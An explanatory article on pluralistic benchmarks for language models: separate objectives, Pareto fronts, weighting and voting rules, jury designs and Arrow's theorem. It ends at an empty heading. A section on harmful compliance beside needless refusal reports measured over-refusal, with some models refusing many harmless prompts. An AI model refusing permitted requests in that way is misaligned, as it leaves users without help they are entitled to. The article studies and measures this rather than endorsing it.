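# Pluralistic benchmarks for language models: scoring several objectives, steerable trade-offs and diverse human juries

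## What makes a benchmark pluralistic?

A pluralistic benchmark scores a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on more than one quantity and keeps the scores separate. Most benchmarks give each model a single score, which leaderboards use to rank models. In *Position*, a roadmap for building AI systems that serve people with different values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three benchmark designs that go beyond a single score.

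A benchmark uses a task and a metric as a proxy for an ability or trait that can't be observed directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used this definition to review 445 language-model benchmarks. In their example, GSM8K, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric counts answers that exactly match the key, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A single score does little harm in that case, but 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed targeted something composite, such as the ability to act as an agent, which includes recognising what a user wants and producing well-structured output. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately, but say a combined score can help where no single measure is adequate.

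### What one number leaves out

Results for two OpenAI models show how objectives can conflict. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Accuracy alone therefore ranks o4-mini slightly higher. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. OpenAI concluded that accuracy-only scoreboards reward guessing and recommended penalising confident errors.

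Penalising wrong answers helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a factual-recall benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark's net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpenalised. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon 46 in October 2026. Their hallucination rates, meaning the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, were 50% and 4%. These figures imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Argon answered about 48% correctly and 2% wrongly.

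The near-tie depends on letting one wrong answer cancel one right answer. Someone who thinks a wrong answer should cancel three right ones would put Argon at about 42 and Opus 5.5 at about 13, while someone who doesn't mind errors would prefer Opus 5.5 by 17 points. Two versions of one model also tied this way on an earlier edition of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% to 65.4%) but also hallucinated more (72.6% to 63.6%), so their combined scores came out level (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

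A score can hide disagreement between people in much the same way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a hypothetical case where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A model trained on the average preference learns to answer directly, which serves the 40% poorly.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each compared the same pairs of model answers. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, but the two groups' ratings ranked the six models in the same order.

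That agreement is weaker than it looks, because with only six models, few pairs score closely enough to swap places. Jha estimates that on a ten-model leaderboard, changing the raters would have a 0.86 probability of moving at least one model. Even a stable ranking gives little information about the individual answers that users receive.

### Three designs and the questions they answer

A *multi-objective benchmark* helps people choose a model by reporting each model's score on every objective. Anyone who combines the scores has to say how. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of helpfulness and harmlessness, which are in tension. Developers often set the balance between them implicitly, through the mix of training data or raters' vague preferences. When the two scores are reported separately, a crime fiction publisher and a hospital can use the same results to choose different models.

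A *trade-off steerable benchmark* tests whether one model can be adjusted to strike different balances between objectives. The tester requests several balances in turn and scores each steered version by the balance requested. For example, a company might run the same model as a brainstorming assistant and in a pharmacy's chat window, and ask for more caution in the pharmacy. The 2024 roadmap reports no known standard benchmark of this kind for language models. Not every pair of objectives needs one. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) investigates when a single model can satisfy two objectives jointly and when they require a trade-off.

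A *jury-pluralistic benchmark* measures whom a model satisfies. Its makers choose a jury of people, represent each juror's ratings separately, and combine the ratings by a stated rule. For example, an online forum could score a moderation system using ratings from a jury that gives more say to users who face more harassment. Since jurors can't rate every new answer, a reward model (a model trained to predict how people would rate a response) can stand in for each of them. Sorensen and colleagues still want people to validate the final evaluation.

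### The basic terms, with three models

Suppose a benchmark scores three models on two *objectives*, helpfulness and caution, each from 0 to 1. An objective is a quantity that a benchmark computes for a model, where higher is better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Caution | Average, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Average, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
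| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

A model is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B is a Pareto improvement on C because it beats C on both objectives. Neither A nor B is a Pareto improvement on the other, since A is more helpful and B is more cautious. A is not a Pareto improvement on C either, because C is more cautious than A. The *Pareto front* is the set of models for which no other candidate is a Pareto improvement, and here it contains A and B. The roadmap defines the top of the leaderboard as this whole set.

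To pick one of the two leaders, someone has to choose a *commensurating function*, a rule that turns several objective scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted average. With equal weights, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 and B gets 0.65, so A comes first. With a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on caution, A gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 and B gets 0.67, so B comes first.

If helpfulness has weight *w* and caution has weight 1 − *w*, A's average is 0.5 + 0.4*w* and B's is 0.7 − 0.1*w*, so the two are equal at *w* = 0.4. C is always exactly 0.1 below B, so no such average can rank C first. We can therefore rule out C without agreeing on the weights, but choosing between A and B requires a judgment about the weights that further testing can't settle. The net score of AA-Omniscience is also a commensurating function, and it includes a judgment about how bad an error is.

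A *welfare function* combines jurors' ratings into one score, as a commensurating function combines scores on different objectives. Suppose one juror's ratings of A and B match the equal-weight column (0.70 for A and 0.65 for B) and a second juror's match the other column (0.62 for A and 0.67 for B). If the welfare function is the mean, A and B tie at 0.66. If it is the minimum, which uses only the less satisfied juror's rating, B wins by 0.65 to 0.62.

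The example is simpler than practice, where jurors rate single answers to single questions and their ratings need not follow any formula. The mean and the minimum are two members of a larger family of welfare functions, which differ in how much they favour the worst-off juror.

### A pluralistic benchmark is not a pluralistic model

All of this concerns how testers score models. The roadmap separately defines what makes a *model* pluralistic, based on its outputs. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates these definitions with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

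- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.)
- A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a requested view. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it answers consistently from that priority.
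- A *distributionally pluralistic* model matches a population's answer frequencies. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, it gives those answers in about those proportions.

Researchers have not studied the three kinds of pluralism equally. In their survey of work available by mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by the kind of pluralism each tested and the people it used as a reference, counting some papers more than once. Of the 38 resulting entries, 4 concerned Overton pluralism, 16 steerable and 18 distributional. These counts depend on strict entry rules and don't cover the whole field.

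A benchmark can be pluralistic when the models that do well on it are not, and vice versa. A test that reports only how far a model's answer frequencies lie from those in an opinion poll measures distributional pluralism, but the test itself is not pluralistic because it yields one number for one objective. A model can also do well on a jury-pluralistic benchmark by always giving the one compromise answer that most jurors will tolerate, in which case its users would never learn that anyone disagreed. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that consensus and welfare goals, such as broad agreement or a better result for the worst-served group, may be worth pursuing but do not preserve the full spread of opinion. They want evaluators who combine these aims to report the welfare gain alongside any loss in the range or frequency of views.

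### Why want pluralism, and where not to

Some of Sorensen and colleagues' reasons are practical. People can customise a system only if somebody has worked out which values they may want to adjust and how well the system follows those adjustments. Developers also now build general-purpose models for many tasks and many kinds of user, and a single objective such as the average preference is a poor measure of how well a model serves them all. Their technical argument is that training on average preferences treats variation between people as noise, even though it contains information that a model could learn from.

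Other reasons are moral and political. Many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself, and the authors think AI systems should support human diversity. They add that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

The same paper also offers some evidence that standard training works against one kind of pluralism. The researchers compared models before and after alignment training, the stage in which developers fit a model to human instructions and preferences. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answer frequencies are identical, to measure how much each model's answers to survey questions differed from people's. For US respondents, the distance rose after alignment from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It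 rose in nearly every comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the researchers could not confirm that the "before" and "after" models were versions of the same model. The models are old now, and the result applies only to distributional pluralism. A model whose answer frequencies differ from a population's might still present a good range of views or steer well.

How much people disagree also varies with the subject. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. OpenAI then changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, while keeping one set of rules for everyone.

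The roadmap doesn't recommend pluralism everywhere. A company using a model for customer support wants tightly controlled behaviour, not answers that vary to mirror public opinion. Pluralism is also less necessary where one objective is plainly correct, as in a two-player game. Each kind of pluralistic model has its own hazard. A model that matches a population's distribution of opinions voices the harmful ones in proportion, one that presents a range of "reasonable" views creates false balance if the range is badly drawn, and one that anyone can steer needs limits on where it may be steered. Sorensen and colleagues add that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions at once, and they leave open whose values a system should follow.

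Many value pluralists in philosophy hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no exchange rate between them. Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks are incompatible with this view, because every steering request depends on such a rate, and that their jury design also requires values to be commensurable. This is less of a problem for a multi-objective benchmark. Its users can compare the scores on each objective, discard C because B is better on both, and decline to put A and B on a single scale.

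## What does a benchmark with several objectives report?

A multi-objective benchmark reports a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each objective. Readers can work out the Pareto front from the table, but there is no overall winner unless one model is a Pareto improvement on all the others. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the front can be "quite large". A front that contains nearly every model does little to help someone choose one.

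### HELM and MACHIAVELLI

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced HELM, an early benchmark of this kind. They first mapped the uses and qualities that a benchmark might cover, then picked 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of metric. A scenario combines a task, a subject area and a language, such as summarising news in English. The metrics are:

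- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, or accuracy when the input contains changes such as typos
- fairness, or accuracy when the input changes in ways such as dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM measures qualities like toxicity on the same scenarios as accuracy where possible, and covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. It also evaluates 30 models under the same conditions. Earlier benchmarks often left qualities like toxicity to separate datasets. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common, so nobody could have compared them on a single Pareto front.

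The separate columns show differences that a single "harm" score would hide. In head-to-head comparisons, T0++ was the most toxic model but among the three with the least gender bias. OpenAI's davinci was among the four most biased but one of the less toxic.

HELM's metrics don't have to conflict, but the two objectives in MACHIAVELLI easily can. Pan and colleagues released this benchmark in 2023, and Sorensen and colleagues cite it as another example. It scores the reward a model earns in games and how well the model avoids harmful conduct while earning it. A model that wins by harmful means and one that gives up points to avoid them can both be on the Pareto front.

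### Harmful compliance beside needless refusal

A test that measures only harmful compliance gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both harmful compliance and refusal of harmless requests in open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of their four test sets, OR-Bench, has 80,359 harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous, and 655 harmful ones. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are five of the 22 models in their results, with 95% intervals. Lower is better in both columns.

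| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% ± 0.01 | 13.79% ± 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% ± 0.03 | 15.69% ± 2.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 0.00% ± 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% ± 0.22 | 0.30% ± 0.42 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% ± 0.34 | 11.70% ± 2.46 |

Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the front of all 22. Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than any other model and still answered many harmful ones unsafely. Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely (−0.03).

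Which models are on the front depends on the test set. In the published figures for ToxiGen, a set of hate speech and harmless statements about demographic groups, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the front. On XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, Qwen-2.5-72B made neither kind of error and was the only model on the front. The choice of judge also matters, but mainly for the harmful compliance rate. When Al Hasan and Biswas added a second language model as judge, the refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36.

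Most of these models are old. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pairing on newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and did observe a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Each of its 1,235 tasks contains two prompts with similar keywords, one that seeks dangerous help, for example with a chemical weapon, and one that is harmless. The benchmark reports a risk score for the dangerous prompts and a refusal rate for the harmless ones.

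The risk score is itself a weighted average. Yes-or-no questions check each response for particular harmful content, and each question has a weight from 1 to 3, based on severity tiers that Korean policy experts drew up. Suppose a task has three questions, with weights 1, 2 and 3. A response with only the most severe content scores 3/6 = 0.5, and so does a response with both of the milder kinds. Someone who thinks the first response is much worse can't tell the two apart by their risk scores. Some trade-offs therefore remain inside individual objectives even when a benchmark reports the objectives separately.

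*CyberDualEval* (2026) is a benchmark of computer-security requests that could serve defenders or attackers. Its main metric combines the two kinds of error by adding the rate of correct compliance to the rate of correct refusal and subtracting 1. Like the net score of AA-Omniscience, such a sum may not show which errors a model makes. On OR-Bench, subtracting both failure rates from 100 gives 88.6 for Llama-3-8B, whose failures are almost all refusals, and 86.2 for Mistral-7B, whose failures are almost all unsafe answers. *CyberDualEval* also reports separate scores for useful help and for dangerous help.

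### Why the front fills up

To be a Pareto improvement on another model, a model must score at least as well on every objective, so adding objectives leaves more models on the Pareto front.

To see how fast this happens, suppose *m* models have independent random scores on *d* objectives, with no ties. Let E(*d*, *m*) be the expected number of models on the front. With one objective only the best model is on it, so E(1, *m*) = 1. For more objectives,

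E(*d*, *m*) = E(*d* − 1, 1)/1 + E(*d* − 1, 2)/2 + … + E(*d* − 1, *m*)/*m*.

The formula follows from sorting the models by the last objective, best first. Only the models above the *k*-th one can be a Pareto improvement on it, so the *k*-th model is on the front exactly when it is on the front of the first *k* models judged by the other *d* − 1 objectives. That smaller front has E(*d* − 1, *k*) members on average, and each of the *k* models is equally likely to be on it, so the *k*-th model has an E(*d* − 1, *k*)/*k* chance of being on the front. Adding these chances for all the models gives the expected size of the whole front. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for the chance that any one model is on the front.

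With three models and two objectives, the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. A third objective raises it to 1/1 + 1.5/2 + 1.83/3 = 2.36. For 20 models the formula gives:

| Objectives | Expected number on the front, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 17.9 |
| 9 | 19.4 |

Adding models to the leaderboard does little to stop the front from including nearly all of them. Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that, for a large number of models *m*, nearly all are on the front once the number of objectives passes about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of *m*. At that threshold, an average of one model is left off the front, and each further objective halves that average. For 20 models the threshold is between eight and nine objectives, and doubling the number of models raises it by only two.

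In simulated optimisation problems, the share of possible solutions on the Pareto front also grows with the number of objectives. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), under 5% were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with 20.

The same difficulty arises in evolutionary search, where a program repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. Corne and Knowles (2007) explain in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* that once almost every candidate is on the front, choosing by Pareto improvement is close to choosing at random. One remedy they review ranks the candidates on a front by how few objectives are needed to keep them there. A model that stays on the front for every pair of objectives ranks above one that stays there only when all five are counted. This ranking requires no weights, but it favours all-rounders over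 specialists.

### Correlated scores

On most leaderboards, a model that leads on one test often leads on others, which makes Pareto improvements more common than they would be if scores were independent. With two models and two independent objectives, the chance that one model beats the other on both is 1/2. If the scores are normally distributed, the chance is about 0.80 when their correlation is 0.8 and about 0.20 when it is −0.8. Conflicting objectives therefore produce larger Pareto fronts than independent ones.

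If HELM's seven metrics were independent, about 26 of its 30 models would be on the Pareto front. But Liang and colleagues found extremely strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness in every scenario. They attribute this partly to their choice of measures, since HELM's robustness and fairness scores both measure accuracy on altered inputs. These three metrics therefore provide much less information than three independent ones would.

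*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites Ruan and colleagues (2024) and Hardt (2025) as further evidence that benchmark performance often has few underlying dimensions, and sometimes nearly one. If there were exactly one, a single number for each model would predict all of its scores.

Scores that depend on only a few underlying dimensions can still produce a large front. Liang and colleagues found that within a family of models, larger versions were consistently more accurate but cost more to run. Every version is therefore on the family's front for accuracy and cost, even though size predicts both scores. The front shrinks when the objectives improve together, but a single dimension can also improve one and worsen the other.

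### Which objectives, and who picks them?

The number of objectives strongly affects the Pareto front, so the way a benchmark's makers divide them up can matter as much as the models. HELM's results could count as 98 objectives, one for each combination of scenario and metric it measures, or as seven, one for each metric, if someone averages over the scenarios. With 98, hardly any model would be a Pareto improvement on another unless the scores were very strongly correlated. Averaging makes the table easier to use, but it requires a weight for each scenario and can hide opposite patterns. For example, the more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, one of HELM's tests of common-sense reasoning, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, another of those tests.

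Dividing scores more finely can also show which groups the errors affect most. On ToxiGen, Airavata answered 4.2% of harmful prompts unsafely overall, but the rate was 2.6% for prompts about Asian people and 9.0% for prompts about people with mental disabilities. However, each part has a smaller sample, so its score is less precise. If OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts were split evenly among its ten categories, each would have about 65, and a failure rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the full set.

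Two objectives may also measure the same thing. Adding an exact copy of an objective leaves the front unchanged but counts that objective twice in an equal-weight average. A noisy copy can enlarge the front, because a model that is actually worse on both may score higher on one by chance. Corne and Knowles describe pruning the list by dropping objectives that correlate highly with others, or by finding a smaller set that preserves as many of the Pareto improvements as possible.

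Even when two metrics are highly correlated across models, one model can be an important exception. On HELM's NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the testers altered the inputs. A benchmark that had dropped robustness as redundant would not have shown this drop.

The people who build a benchmark usually choose its objectives. HELM published its full map of scenarios and metrics, so readers can see what it doesn't cover, such as question answering in neglected English dialects and measures of trustworthiness. *CyberDualEval* uses an adjustable threshold to separate safe requests from risky ones and reports usefulness and threat at several settings, so readers can use the results for the threshold they prefer. Neither practice gives the people affected by a model a say in what the benchmark measures.

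### Sampling error

A benchmark uses a sample of possible questions, so small leads may be due to chance. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A lead of half a point therefore doesn't establish a Pareto improvement. For that lead to equal two standard errors, each model would have to answer about 51,000 questions.

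Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, there are 55 that only the first model gets right and 50 that only the second gets right. The first model leads by half a point, but the standard error of its lead is about √105 / 1,000, or 1.0 point, so the lead is still too small to rely on.

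Measurement error can distort the Pareto front by creating false improvements or hiding real ones. If two equally good models are measured with independent errors on two objectives, there is a 1/2 chance that one will appear to be a Pareto improvement on the other. With five objectives the chance is only 1/16, but real improvements become easier to miss. A model that is much better than another on one objective and exactly equal on the other four will score at least as well on all four only about one time in 16, so the worse model can stay on the front when it doesn't belong there.

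In the OR-Bench results, DeepSeek-R1-32B is off the front because Mistral-7B did better on both measures. That exclusion is uncertain, because Mistral's lead on harmful compliance is 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the errors are independent. Qwen-2.5-32B's interval of ± 0.00 is also misleading. The usual formula gives an interval of zero width whenever a test finds no failures, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.46% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 655 prompts.

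Testers can guard against false claims of Pareto improvement by deciding in advance the largest loss they will ignore. They would then report a Pareto improvement only if the intervals rule out a larger loss on every objective and show a gain on at least one.

Such intervals leave out errors that come from the test's format. Liang and colleagues found that the model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt, and 30.2% when one prompt listed all the answers after some worked examples. More questions in the same format would not have revealed that difference.

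## Can several scores be combined into one fair ranking?

A Pareto front shows which models to rule out, but ranking models on a leaderboard requires a rule for combining the objectives. Most benchmarks average the scores or the ranks. Another option is to compare models in pairs and count the objectives on which each one wins. None of these rules works well in every case.

Gordienko and colleagues give these figures for three older models, taken from HELM's results on Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for time and length.

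| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Each model is best on one objective and worst on another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

### Weighted means

A weighted mean requires a common scale, so someone has to decide how many seconds are worth a point of accuracy. Combining the raw numbers leaves that decision to the choice of units. If we subtract time and length from accuracy, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tie at −1.01 and Qwen1.5 comes last at −1.83. If we measure length in kilobytes instead of bytes, Qwen1.5 comes first, with 0.17 to GPT-4's 0.16.

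Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 100 does not ensure that each test counts equally in an average. If models range from 20 to 90 on one test and from 70 to 75 on another, the first test largely determines their ranking by average score. Zhang and Hardt (2024) add in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a point may be easier to gain on one task than on another, in which case an average favours developers who work on the easier task.

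The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score, is a weighted mean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | Evaluations and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
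| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15% (accuracy 10%, avoiding hallucination 5%), HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their plain average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The two can differ slightly because Artificial Analysis freezes one of the inputs when it adds a model. A laboratory that put 70% of the weight on science and 10% on each of the other categories would give the model 18.2, while an office that put the 70% on knowledge work instead would give it 34.8.

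How much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another depends on how the scores are scaled, as well as on the published weights. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to the index, as much as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, a test of difficult academic questions. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, with the same weights, 100 Elo points would be worth 15 percentage points on HLE-Diamond.

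AA-Omniscience results are scored in two ways that weigh correct answers against wrong ones differently, and the two rank Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in opposite orders. On the test's own net score, where one wrong answer cancels one right answer, Opus 5.5 narrowly led Argon. The index instead gives 10% weight to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Opus 5.5, with about 65% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, would get 6.5 + 2.5 = 9.0 index points. Argon, with about 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, would get 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6.

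### How much do the weights matter?

The choice of weights sometimes hardly affects the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents on running a store and gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. When its makers recalculated the ranking of seven models with 0.5 for business and 0.4 for reliability, only two models changed places. Gemini 3.8 Flash had led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538 but now trailed it by 0.608 to 0.619. The published figures imply that the top four models come in the same order on business and on reliability, so shifting weight between those two objectives could not reorder them.

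The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks, is much more sensitive to the choice of weights. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) re-ranked the leaderboard's 4,576 models using random weights and found that the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks. Scores on two others, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so equal weights counted nearly the same thing twice.

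When two benchmarks conflict, no choice of weights can represent both well. In a selected group of 188 models, MATH had a correlation of −0.64 with MuSR, a reasoning test. If two scores have correlation *r*, any combined score has a correlation of at most √((1 + *r*)/2) with at least one of them. Here the limit is √(0.36/2) = 0.42. But the conflict depends on which models are in the group. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5 because larger models did better on both tests. This raises the limit to 0.87.

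Some leaderboards let readers adjust the weights. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Dynaboard does this for metrics such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Adjustable weights make the judgment about which metrics matter most visible, but readers still need to know what a point on each metric is worth.

### Win rates

A mean win rate replaces scores with ranks. It is the share of the other models that a given model beats on each objective, averaged across objectives. HELM ranked models this way. This gives the same ranking as a Borda count, a voting method in which the last of *m* candidates on a ballot gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to *m* − 1 for the first.

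Units no longer matter, since kilobytes and bytes give the same ranks, but a narrow win now counts as much as a large one. On Formal Logic, each model comes first once, second once and third once, so they tie with 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points each.

A worse problem is that the distance between two models depends on how many others finish between them. Zhang and Hardt show this with three models on nine tasks. Four tasks rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, so they tie for first place. Adding a fourth model, W, changes the orders to X, Y, W, Z on the first four tasks, Y, W, Z, X on the next three, and Z, X, Y, W on the last two. X and Y keep the same order relative to each other on every task, but Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y now has 19 wins and X has 16.

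Adding a model to a combined ranking can change the order of the models already in it. For each MMLU subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. In High School World History, adding Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude down the ranking for time. The count of 44 includes swaps anywhere in the 15, many of which would matter little to someone choosing a model.

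Other voting rules are less sensitive to new entrants. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed eight rules for benchmarks and tested several on GLUE, a set of language tasks with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two. The order changed an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it. It never changed under the ordinary mean, because a system's average doesn't depend on its rivals. However, Copeland's rule left more systems tied. The choice of rule also moved GLUE's human baseline by up to 13 places.

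### Majority comparisons and cycles

If we compared two models only with each other, their order would never depend on a third. Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it does better on more objectives. Like the win rate, this rule ignores units and the size of each win.

Applied to Formal Logic, it gives:

- GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, on accuracy and length.
- Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, on accuracy and time.
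- GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, on time and length.

The results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are therefore easy to find, but they may not be common, because one cycle among thousands of combinations was enough to count a subject. The search covered every set of three metrics from a list of six, some of which overlapped, such as length in bytes and length in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The Formal Logic cycle also depends on length, which hardly matters in a multiple-choice exam with answers of one or two characters.

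A second experiment gives a better idea of the frequency. The researchers tested every combination of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects. Majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. But four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how strictly an answer had to match the answer key. With only one accuracy metric, plus time and length, the figure was 80.8%.

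Leaderboards with more models are more likely to contain a cycle. With three metrics, the rankings were consistent in 98.3% of cases for three models and 80.0% for nine. But a cycle doesn't always prevent a clear winner. With accuracy, time and length, one model beat every other in 3,965 of 4,731 cases, including 140 where the full ranking was inconsistent. Where there is no such winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On Formal Logic, that group contains all three models.

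### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. For a benchmark with at least three models and two objectives, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** a model that beats another on every objective ranks above it overall.
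- **Non-dictatorship:** no single objective always decides the order, whatever the others show.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how each objective ranks those two.

Win rates violate independence, and majority comparisons violate social ordering. Ranking models by accuracy alone satisfies both conditions but makes accuracy a dictator. The theorem doesn't cover the weighted mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, which requires a common scale.

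Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to all benchmarks that combine rankings. Gordienko and colleagues object that it is unreasonable here to require universal domain, meaning that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. Voters may hold any combination of views, but a benchmark's metrics are related to each other. Two versions of accuracy will rarely give opposite rankings, and larger models tend to be both more accurate and slower. Arrow's theorem rules out only a rule that works on every combination, so a benchmark can still use one that fails only on combinations its metrics never produce.

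The disagreement is partly about when someone chooses the rule. Someone who already has the results can check them for cycles, but a leaderboard's makers have to choose a rule before they see next year's models, and a pattern that holds today may not last. The objection is therefore strongest where we have reason to expect the pattern to continue, as with several measures of the same ability.

### Single-peaked rankings

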